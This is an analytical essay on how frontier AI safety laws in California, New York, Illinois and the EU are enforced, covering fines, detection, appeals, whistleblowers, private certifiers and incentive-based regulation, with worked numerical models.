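Before a firm pays a fine, someone has to discover the breach, an official has to decide to pursue it, the official has to prove it, and the penalty has to survive an appeal. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105

or about 10%, even though none of the steps is unlikely in itself. (The numbers are invented.)

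Discovery depends heavily on what developers disclose. SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but defines the term narrowly. A model's weights are the trained parameters needed to run it. Their theft, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. The Assembly committee noted that late amendments limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

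The public cannot easily check what developers report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. From January 2027, the state must issue an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice a breach. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific catastrophic danger. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover her legal fees if she wins, but the law offers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. An AI researcher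 with millions of dollars in company shares would risk a great deal to help the state collect $1 million.

Violations are harder to prove when the firm has written the rule. SB 53 penalizes large developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework is less likely to be penalized than one with a precise framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

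The other laws also restrict when penalties apply. The Commission has to show that a developer broke the AI Act intentionally or negligently. In California, a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. These conditions protect honest researchers, who are often wrong about new models, but they also give dishonest developers a defence.

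An official who could prove a violation may still decide not to sue. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. The law lets employees sue over retaliation, but it doesn't give members of the public a right to sue if a model harms them. A lawsuit against a frontier firm could easily cost the state more in lawyers and expert witnesses than the $1 million it might win. An attorney general might sue anyway to warn other developers or impress voters, but would have to take the money from other cases. The firms' leverage over governments can also make officials reluctant to act.

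Finally, the firm can challenge the fine in court. The Commission must show a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Suppose a court confirms a $1.2 billion fine after seven years, and the firm could have earned 10% a year on the money in the meantime. The fine is then worth about $616 million in today's terms, so a 10% chance of paying it deters gains of up to about $62 million, roughly half as much as if the firm had to pay immediately. Interest on the unpaid fine would offset part of this reduction.

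### Orders, bans and personal liability

A regulator can hurt a firm more quickly by restricting its sales than by fining it. The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to limit access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Suppose the firm with a turnover of $40 billion earns a fifth of that in the EU. It would lose about $22 million for each day off the EU market, and after 55 days the loss would equal the maximum fine. The firm would not get that revenue back if it won an appeal years later.

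Italy has both restricted and fined OpenAI. At the end of March 2023 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Four weeks later the service returned with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024, more than a year and a half after OpenAI made its main changes, the Garante fined it €15 million for the conduct that had prompted the order. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and appealed.

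The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer how the company handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing that data. Such a ban can still protect people from a product, but it gives a firm little reason to change the product if the firm does not value the market.

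SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a release. Under that law, the attorney general can ask a court only for money, though other state laws might allow a court order. The federal FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, but Congress has not passed it.

A regulator may also threaten executives with personal penalties. This can work where a fine does not, since shareholders pay the fine while the chief executive keeps her bonus. None of the published penalties in the three state laws applies to executives personally. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers social media and some chatbots, allows senior managers to be prosecuted if they fail to ensure that their company answers the regulator's questions.

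Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, shows why a regulator might want the power to hold directors personally liable. Clearview built a database of billions of faces from photographs on the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, but it had no office in the EU and carried on. The Dutch regulator added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024 and announced that it would look into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Directors who travel to Europe or own property there have more to lose than a company with no presence there. Personal liability may also do harm if able people refuse to take responsibility for safety, or if managers stop writing down their doubts.

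### Enforcement by December 2026

There has been little time to enforce any of these laws. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties, to have a safety framework and submit to audits, begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

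California's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53, even after the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. That could mean that firms are obeying the law or that the state isn't enforcing it. The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints, due from January, should help show which. If they report dozens of incidents and there are still no lawsuits, for instance, it would be reasonable to ask whether the state had investigated any of them.

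The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. An investigation usually starts with a request for information, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect or misleading answer even if it never proves a breach of the safety rules.

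The Commission does not seem to have issued a fine under Article 101 so far, and doing so within four months would have been extraordinarily fast. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took 26 months. It sent X a request for information in October 2023, opened formal proceedings that December, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company in December 2025. At that speed, a request that reached an AI developer in August 2026 would lead to a fine in October 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model in question several times.

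An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC had already opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data, and it has never announced a result. In September 2025 it also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders were for a study, whose findings can inform a later case but carry no penalty themselves.

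The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives customers. It first obtains an order and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The payment was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, three times the share that the AI Act allows, yet Facebook's shares rose on the day newspapers reported the figure. Investors had evidently feared something worse, such as limits on how the company used data.

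An agency can also cancel an order. In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The Trump administration had told the FTC to review past cases that might burden AI innovation. A developer that expects a friendlier administration therefore has some reason to delay a settlement.

### The record under European privacy and competition law

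Europe has fined large technology companies for much longer under other laws, several of which allow higher fines than the AI Act. The limit is 4% of worldwide turnover under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and 10% under its competition law and the Digital Markets Act.

| Case | Fine | What happened to the fine | What happened to the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping results (2017) | €2.42 billion | The Court of Justice upheld it in 2024. | Google let rival shopping sites bid for places in its results. Many rivals complained that this did not help. |
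| Google, Android phones (2018) | €4.34 billion | A court cut it to about €4.1 billion in 2022, and Google appealed again. | Google loosened its contracts with phone makers and offered users a choice of search engine. |
| Google, search advertising contracts (2019) | €1.49 billion | A court annulled it in 2024. | Google had dropped the disputed terms in 2016. |
| Meta, transfers of data to the US (2023) | €1.2 billion | Meta appealed. | The transfers continued under a new EU–US agreement. |
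| Apple, App Store terms (2025) | €500 million | Apple appealed. | Apple changed its terms two months later, under threat of daily penalties. |

Courts had reduced Google's three fines from €8.25 billion to about €6.5 billion by the end of 2024. The delay was a bigger problem than the reductions. The Commission opened the shopping case in 2010, fined Google in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. If a case against an AI developer took as long, the developer would have 14 years to benefit from any lead over its competitors that it gained by breaking a rule.

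Companies have paid privacy fines even more slowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Between 2020 and early 2026 it imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million. Irish law does not require a company to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and the companies have appealed against nearly all the large ones. They may eventually have to pay most of the total, but managers who expect to leave before then may not worry much about it.

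Larger fines did not consistently lead to larger changes in conduct. Google's share of the European search market stayed at around 90% after the largest fine. Google had dropped its advertising terms in 2016, shortly after the Commission sent formal charges and about two and a half years before it fined Google over them. Apple resisted changing its terms for years, then changed them within a 60-day deadline, after which the Commission could have fined it for each day of delay.

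Daily penalties give a firm more reason to end a breach than a single large fine, which costs the same whether or not the firm changes its conduct afterwards. A daily penalty stops when the breach stops, so it makes each further day unprofitable. The Digital Markets Act allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For the AI developer with a turnover of $40 billion a year, that would be about $5.5 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties for developers of general-purpose models but sets no rate, so the Commission may find them hard to use.

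Another limit on penalties is that a firm whose breach is common across an industry can sometimes wait for the law to change. The Irish regulator fined Meta and gave it about five months to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. Seven weeks later, the Commission approved a new agreement with Washington that made such transfers legal again. European and American officials had wanted an agreement anyway because thousands of other companies depended on the transfers.

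### When a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

Strict enforcement is not always enough, because a firm can also respond to a rule that binds another firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening hospital patients. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company or both.

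The regulator moves first and announces the minimums. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁, of which the developer gets a share δ. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

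specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and suppose that the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rule, each maximizes its profit by adding 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49 and sets no requirement for the developer. This seems harmless because the product already exceeds that minimum.

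| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The developer stops investing in safety because the law now forces the specialist to make up the difference. Without the rule, stopping would have been a mistake, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and the developer's profit would have fallen to 0.125. The specialist accepts the bad deal because it still makes a tiny profit and would make none if it refused.

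The loss of safety in this example is small, but a lower minimum can make it larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces the product's safety to that minimum, so a minimum just above 0.375 removes almost a quarter of it. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the specialist alone will reduce safety however the revenue is split, unless one company takes all of it.

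Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.25, more than it made without any rule. A private promise would not have achieved this, because the specialist would have gained by cutting its effort once the developer had paid for a safer model. The rule makes the promise binding, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

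This is an argument against regulating mainly the uses of AI, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the EU to do in 2023. The model applies less well to SB 53 and similar laws, which set no minimum level of safety. It also leaves out harm to anyone other than the customer, which a company has less reason to prevent because doing so may bring in no revenue.

Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strict enough for everyone to comply, so "weak" in their title refers to a low safety standard, not a low fine. But the specialist in the example has a strong motive to cheat. Once the developer has added nothing, the specialist would earn 0.0625 by ignoring the minimum and 0.0049 by meeting it. To deter cheating, the expected fine has to exceed the difference of 0.0576, which is almost 12 times the specialist's profit from complying. If the developer counts on the specialist to comply and the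 fine is too small, the product's safety level is only 0.25, half of what it would be with no rule.

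## How well do incentives constrain frontier AI firms?

To fine a firm, the state has to detect a violation and then prove it. The state can shift some of this work to firms by rewarding those that show they comply. Firms then have a reason to produce evidence that they would hide from a prosecutor, although someone still has to judge that evidence.

Suppose that compliance costs a firm c, and that the firm gets a reward worth V if a verifier approves it. The verifier approves a compliant firm with probability a and a non-compliant one with probability b. Complying pays if

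(a − b)V > c

If the reward is worth $100 million, and a careful verifier approves 95% of compliant firms and 15% of noncompliant firms, a firm will spend up to $80 million on compliance. If a lenient verifier approves 90% of noncompliant firms, the firm will spend no more than $5 million, because it would probably get the reward without complying. A larger reward strengthens the incentive to comply but also gives the firm more reason to influence the verifier.

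### Five ways to reward compliance

| Design | Who pays | What someone verifies | How a firm can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour (protection from some lawsuits) | The developer pays for the audit. Injured people lose some claims. | That the developer meets a safety standard | Lobby for an easy standard |
| Government purchasing conditions | Taxpayers, through the price | That the product meets the contract's terms | Sell a safer version to the government than to everyone else |
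| Liability insurance priced by risk | The developer, through premiums | The developer's safeguards and past accidents | Hide risks from the insurer, or take less care once insured |
| Licensed private regulators that compete for firms | The developer, sometimes with government money | That the developer meets targets set by the government | Hire the most lenient regulator |
| Menus of contracts | The government pays for work, or the developer pays an entry fee | Costs or test results | Exaggerate costs, or combine bad models so that they pass a test |

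Governments already attach conditions to what they buy. A cloud company that wants US federal customers normally goes through FedRAMP, a security programme in which the company usually pays an accredited assessor to test its service. If a $200 million contract would bring in $40 million of profit, a supplier interested only in that profit will accept conditions that cost it up to $40 million. A firm with other concerns may refuse conditions that would cost it less, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The conditions also depend on who is in office. In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral", a condition that has little to do with safety.

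Insurance works best when an insurer can estimate the risk. If better testing cut a developer's yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected yearly cost would fall by $10 million. If the insurer lowered the premium by that much, the developer would gain from any testing that cost less than that. But insurers have little experience of AI accidents. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. An insurer also considers only the losses it would have to pay, so if a policy covers $1 billion, the premium will be the same whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $50 billion.

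Insurers also need to be able to predict what courts will award. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance in the 1980s because nobody could tell what juries would award. A safe harbour would make awards easier to predict by ruling out some claims, but developers would then have no reason to insure against those claims, and insurers would have no reason to check the safeguards.

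### The case for private governance

Dean Ball wrote his paper as a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that later sponsored a California bill based on similar ideas. His plan combines a safe harbour with competing private regulators. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join once a year. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to harm someone, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of civil claims for injury and damage). The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

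Ball thinks courts are badly suited to setting the first standards for AI. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of the subject, and they rule only on the cases that reach them. About half the money from tort cases goes to lawyers and administration. He also compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate victims of telephone fraud. He thinks private bodies could adapt faster than a single government agency, and that some could specialise, for example in open-weight models.

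The comparison with telephones is weaker than the rest of the argument. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for criminal use. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests as one of the tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to do this well, and under Ball's plan the certifier would have to give them that reason instead.

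The plan also shifts losses onto victims. If criminals used a certified model to steal $50 million, the victims could sue the criminals but not the developer, and criminals are often hard to find. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, so that victims could still sue developers over the disasters that worry people most.

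How many developers would seek certification depends on how much they expect lawsuits to cost them. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $20 million a year will pay up to that amount each year to avoid them. A developer that thinks courts would reject such claims anyway has little reason to seek certification.

### Would firms choose lenient certifiers?

A private certifier earns its fees from the developers that choose it, so it may compete for them by requiring less of them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the bundles of mortgages they sold, and could consult several agencies before choosing one. The ratings had legal weight because American rules made it easier for banks and funds to hold highly rated securities. The official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded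 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also relied on poor data and assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, so how they were paid was only part of the explanation.

Ball's proposal gives developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. If a certifier overlooks one developer's failures, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $200 million. The developer should avoid that certifier if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 5%.

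But the commission might not dare to revoke a licence. There are only a few frontier developers, so one certifier could cover most of the industry, and revocation would immediately expose all its clients to lawsuits, including those that had behaved well. American regulators have never revoked the registration of any of the three largest rating agencies, even after 2008. The commission could give innocent clients six months to find another certifier. That would make revocation easier, but clients would fear it less. A short grace period for clients combined with large fines for the certifier might work better.

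Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own certifiers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund, so that no evaluator would depend financially on one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal. A fund would also have to assign evaluators to developers, because an evaluator that a developer can replace still has a reason to please it. Anthropic is an interested party, as it was in the debates over SB 1047 and SB 53.

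### How should governments pay private regulators?

Ball's plan borrows from "regulatory markets", an idea from the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In a regulatory market, governments set targets and every AI company has to hire a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how a government should pay these regulators to get them to invest in good tests. A bounty pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that misses unsafe conduct.

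In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest. Investing costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a regulator that does not invest catches nobody. Companies see the regulator's decision before choosing how to behave. The table shows a regulator's profit if the payment is 1.2 and companies adapt, behaving safely only when the regulator has invested.

| | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
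|---|---|---|
| Regulator invests, so companies behave safely | −1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Regulator does not invest, so companies behave unsafely | 0 | 0 |

The bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because good regulators deter companies from behaving unsafely and then have nobody to catch. Increasing the bounty does not help, since these regulators still would not earn it. The vigilant payment makes investing worthwhile because a regulator keeps the money when companies behave safely.

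Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. They focused on cases where society would be better off if companies were safe but competition pushes them to take risks. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in the long run and companies stayed unsafe. With vigilant payments, many but not all regulators invested. When companies become safe out of habit, a regulator can stop investing and still keep the whole 1.2, which lets unsafe companies return.

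These results assume that the government always discovers what a regulator has missed. If it discovers only a fraction q of the misses, a regulator facing companies that adapt will invest only if

gq > 1

where g is the payment and 1 is the cost of investing. If the government finds a quarter of the misses, the payment has to exceed 4. As with fines, a low chance of detection weakens the incentive. Larger payments can also do harm in the model by encouraging regulators to slow companies down where the risks are small.

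The government could put more of its effort into checking a few regulators instead of many companies. That would save it a lot of work in an industry with hundreds of developers, but perhaps not in one with five.

### Hidden costs and the reason to capture a regulator

A firm usually knows better than the government how much a safety measure would cost it. If the government pays enough to cover a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm can keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. Offering a menu of contracts can reduce this rent, because a firm reveals something about its costs by choosing among them.

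In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied how this rent affects politics. A firm has a reason to capture its regulator if the regulator could expose its true costs and end the rent. A government that fears capture can therefore offer weaker incentives, which shrink the rent and give the firm less reason to capture the regulator.

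Suppose a government hires a developer to test and secure a model for hospitals. The work would cost a well-prepared developer $80 million and a poorly prepared one $100 million. Both types are equally likely, and only the developer knows which it is. Managers can cut these costs by working harder, and will do so if the company keeps more of the savings. If it keeps a share s of each dollar saved, they cut costs by $40s million, but they want $20s² million for the extra effort.

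The government offers two contracts, one at a fixed price and one that shares savings. Under the fixed price, the developer keeps everything it saves (s = 1). Under the sharing contract, the government covers the costs of a poorly prepared developer, which keeps only a share s of any savings. A well-prepared developer could take the sharing contract too, pass off its $20 million cost advantage as savings and keep $20s million. To stop it from doing so, the fixed price has to leave it the same profit, so its information rent is $20s million. The payments, in millions of dollars, are

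poorly prepared developer: 100 − 40s + 20s²

well-prepared developer: 60 + 20s

An inspector can lower what the government pays. Suppose that when a developer is well prepared, the inspector finds proof of it half the time, and the government then pays that developer only $60 million. That is the well-prepared developer's cost of $80 million, minus savings of $40 million, plus $20 million for effort.

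| Share of savings kept under the sharing contract | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a poorly prepared developer ($ million) | 100 | 85 | 81.3 | 80 |
| Payment to a well-prepared developer, without proof | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Its information rent | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Average payment with an honest inspector | 80 | 75 | 74.4 | 75 |
| Average payment if the inspector hides her proof | 80 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 80 |

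With an honest inspector, the government pays least if the share is 75%. But a well-prepared developer would then lose $15 million if the inspector reported her proof, so it would give her up to $15 million to stay quiet, perhaps through a well-paid job later. If she agrees, the average payment rises to $78.1 million. The government could outbid the developer with a $15 million reward for each proof, but that would cost it just as much. It does better by cutting the share to 50%, which lowers the average payment to $77.5 million and the most the developer would pay her to $10 million.

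This protection reduces cost-cutting. A poorly prepared developer would save $20 million instead of $30 million, and over time the industry might be slower to find cheap ways of testing models. The example assumes that a dollar the developer spends on influence is worth a dollar to the inspector. If she would risk prison by accepting, the developer has to offer more, so the government can safely use stronger incentives.

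The model fits government contracts better than safety laws because AI developers mostly pay for their own compliance. Its reasoning still applies to a law if a legislator sets a deadline that the least prepared developer can meet, because the other developers get time they didn't need and have a reason to hide that they didn't need it. It also applies to safe harbours, since a developer for which certification is worth $200 million has that much at stake in who runs the certifier. Weaker incentives would be less effective against a firm that wants no rule at all, since its main aim is to avoid the cost of complying.

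### Licences that unsafe firms would not want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a menu of licences that would make non-compliant companies choose to stay out of the market. The regulator cannot inspect a company's model and can only test it on a limited sample of cases. The company pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets how much the company may earn depending on its test results.

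The regulator must design the licences so that no non-compliant company can expect to profit from any of them, while every compliant company can expect to profit from at least one. Suppose the fee is $15 million, and a company may earn up to $250 million if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a non-compliant model has at most a 6% chance of passing, its owner can expect to earn no more than 0.06 × $250 million = $15 million, which only covers the fee. A company whose model passes 90% of the time can expect to earn up to $225 million. The regulator does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule, because companies that know their models are non-compliant have no reason to apply.

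This does not work for every rule. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary.) Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be right at least 75% of the time for both men and women. One model is right for 95% of men and 65% of women, and another is right for 65% of men and 95% of women. Both break the rule. But a company that picks one at random for each patient will be right 80% of the time for both groups, so it passes without improving either model.

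The regulator could close this gap by treating all such mixtures as violations, but it would then also reject an honest company whose single model was right 80% of the time for everyone, because both would have the same test results. It could instead set a minimum for a weighted average of the groups' results, but this would allow poor results for one group if another did well enough. Checklists often have the same problem because a company that fails any one item is non-compliant, but a mixture of models that fail different items may pass them all.

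Singh and colleagues tested the idea on small problems. In one, a model had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a carelessly trained model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the carelessly trained model never earned back its fee, while the licence of a more carefully trained model rose to the cap as test results accumulated.

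A frontier model would be much harder to license this way. A sample of test cases may contain nothing like the rare misuse that leads to a catastrophe. A company could also give the regulator a better model than it gives its customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. And no AI law lets a regulator limit a developer's earnings based on its model's test results. For now, the theory is more useful for finding proposed rules that a company could satisfy by combining bad models.

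### What California's two laws offer and require

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers expert verifiers of AI safety, and AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls that state law requires. Neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier or auditor.

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Even this protection was weaker than Ball's safe harbour, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

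Legislators later removed the presumption. By June 2026 the bill relied instead on a new seven-member state commission that would write a minimum standard and an advanced one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, and the trade group TechNet warned of conflicting standards in different states, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards. Dropping them gave the trade groups part of what they wanted, though legislators may also have wanted to avoid the cost of a new body.

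The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The verifiers propose their own methods and report on them every year to the agency and the legislature. A developer may pay its verifier, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule addresses one weakness of the old rating business, in which a rating agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. A developer can still hire a more lenient verifier the following year.

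The developer gets little in return. If someone sues it over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge would probably have let the jury see such an audit anyway. Suppose an audit costs $3 million and raises the developer's chance of winning a $100 million lawsuit by two percentage points. The audit is then worth $2 million in court, so the developer would need another reason to buy it. Ball expected certificates to impress corporate customers, which could be reason enough, but the state will publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

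AB 1405 is stricter, but it binds auditors, not developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only auditors on a state register may check a company's controls for compliance with California's AI laws. They cannot audit their own work or have a financial interest in the company beyond a reasonable fee, and they must report what they could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, but must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem. Accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of some of these rules.

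Legislators weakened one of the law's protections against capture. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

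The register will matter only if other laws create demand for audits. By July 2026 California had enacted none of the several proposed bills that would have required independent audits of AI. Trade groups had argued that there were too few auditors and no agreed standards for them. The two new laws should weaken that argument after 2029, but until then companies can say that California should wait for the register.

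Careful developers are the most likely to use SB 813's verifiers, because a critical audit could be used against a developer in a lawsuit. A developer with something to hide can decline verification and keep selling its models, whereas under Singh and colleagues' scheme a developer that declined would have to leave the market.

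## Do penalties or incentives work better on a firm the government depends on?

A developer that ignores California's new verifiers loses very little. The state could make verification compulsory and fine a developer that refuses, but officials may be unwilling to impose the fine if the state relies on the developer's products, jobs or taxes. Rewarding developers that accept verification avoids a confrontation, although a firm that knows the government needs it can hold out for a bigger reward.

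### A model that combines the two

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Complying with a safety rule costs a firm c, and a firm that complies gets a reward R. If the firm breaks the rule, officials detect and prove the breach with probability d. They then go through with the fine F with probability w, which stands for their willingness to enforce. A firm that cares only about money complies if

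R + dwF ≥ c

The expected penalty, dwF, comes from Becker's deterrence formula, with the chance of paying the fine split into the chance of detection (d) and officials' willingness to impose it (w). Detection depends on inspectors, disclosure rules and whistleblowers. Willingness tends to fall as the government grows more dependent on the firm, because officials fear it would respond to a fine by, for example, withdrawing a service or cancelling an investment.

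Suppose compliance costs a firm $100 million, the fine for a breach is $1.2 billion (the AI Act's maximum for a firm with a turnover of $40 billion), and officials detect and prove 30% of breaches.

| Government's dependence | Willingness to enforce | Expected penalty | Smallest reward that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | $180 million | None |
| High | 0.2 | $72 million | $28 million |
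| Very high | 0.1 | $36 million | $64 million |

The fine is enough by itself as long as willingness stays above about 0.28. At 0.2, the government needs another $28 million of incentive. It could offer a reward, or it could hire more inspectors. If they raised detection from 30% to 42%, the expected penalty would be just over $100 million again. Hiring them would be better than paying the reward if they cost less than $28 million a year.

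Raising the fine could backfire. A fine of $1.67 billion would also close the gap, but officials who hesitate to impose $1.2 billion may hesitate even more over the larger sum. If the chance that they impose the fine fell from 20% to 14%, the expected penalty would be $70 million, slightly less than with the $1.2 billion fine.

Officials sometimes act against a firm they depend on. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the military was still using Claude. Officials may care more about their authority, or about warning other suppliers, than about losing one supplier.

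### Why dependence also makes the reward larger

The $28 million is the least the firm would accept. The most the government would pay depends on its alternative, which is to replace the firm with a rival that complies without a reward. If switching costs $100 million, the government will pay up to that much to avoid it, provided compliance is worth more than that to the public. Two equally patient negotiators might settle on $64 million, halfway between the two figures.

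If dependence grows, so that willingness falls to 0.1 and switching costs $200 million, the firm's minimum rises to $64 million because it has less to fear from a fine. The government's maximum rises to $200 million because the firm is harder to replace. Splitting the difference gives $132 million, which is $32 million more than compliance costs, so the firm would profit from obeying the law. It would get less if it also stood to lose something valuable, such as a large government contract, from a failed deal.

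A government can reward a firm without paying it. In the draft Great American AI Act, for example, the reward for accepting federal safety rules was a three-year block on some state laws. This costs the Treasury nothing, so legislators may agree to it more easily than to a payment, but people in the states lose any protection those laws would have given them.

A reward also has to stop when the firm stops complying. Suppose an agency pays the $28 million automatically and can cancel it only after proving a breach. If the agency has a 30% chance of detecting a breach and a 20% chance of being willing to act on it, a firm that breaches would lose the money only 6% of the time. The $28 million payment would then give the firm an incentive to comply worth only about $1.7 million.

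The government would do better to reward the firm only after it has proved its compliance to someone who does not need its products. For example, a judge can refuse a safe harbour more easily than an official can withhold payment from her own supplier, because the judge does not have to worry about the agency's software.

### Persuasion first, with punishment in reserve

Regulators long argued about whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to use both in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with the most common at the bottom:

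1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. a criminal penalty
5. suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence.

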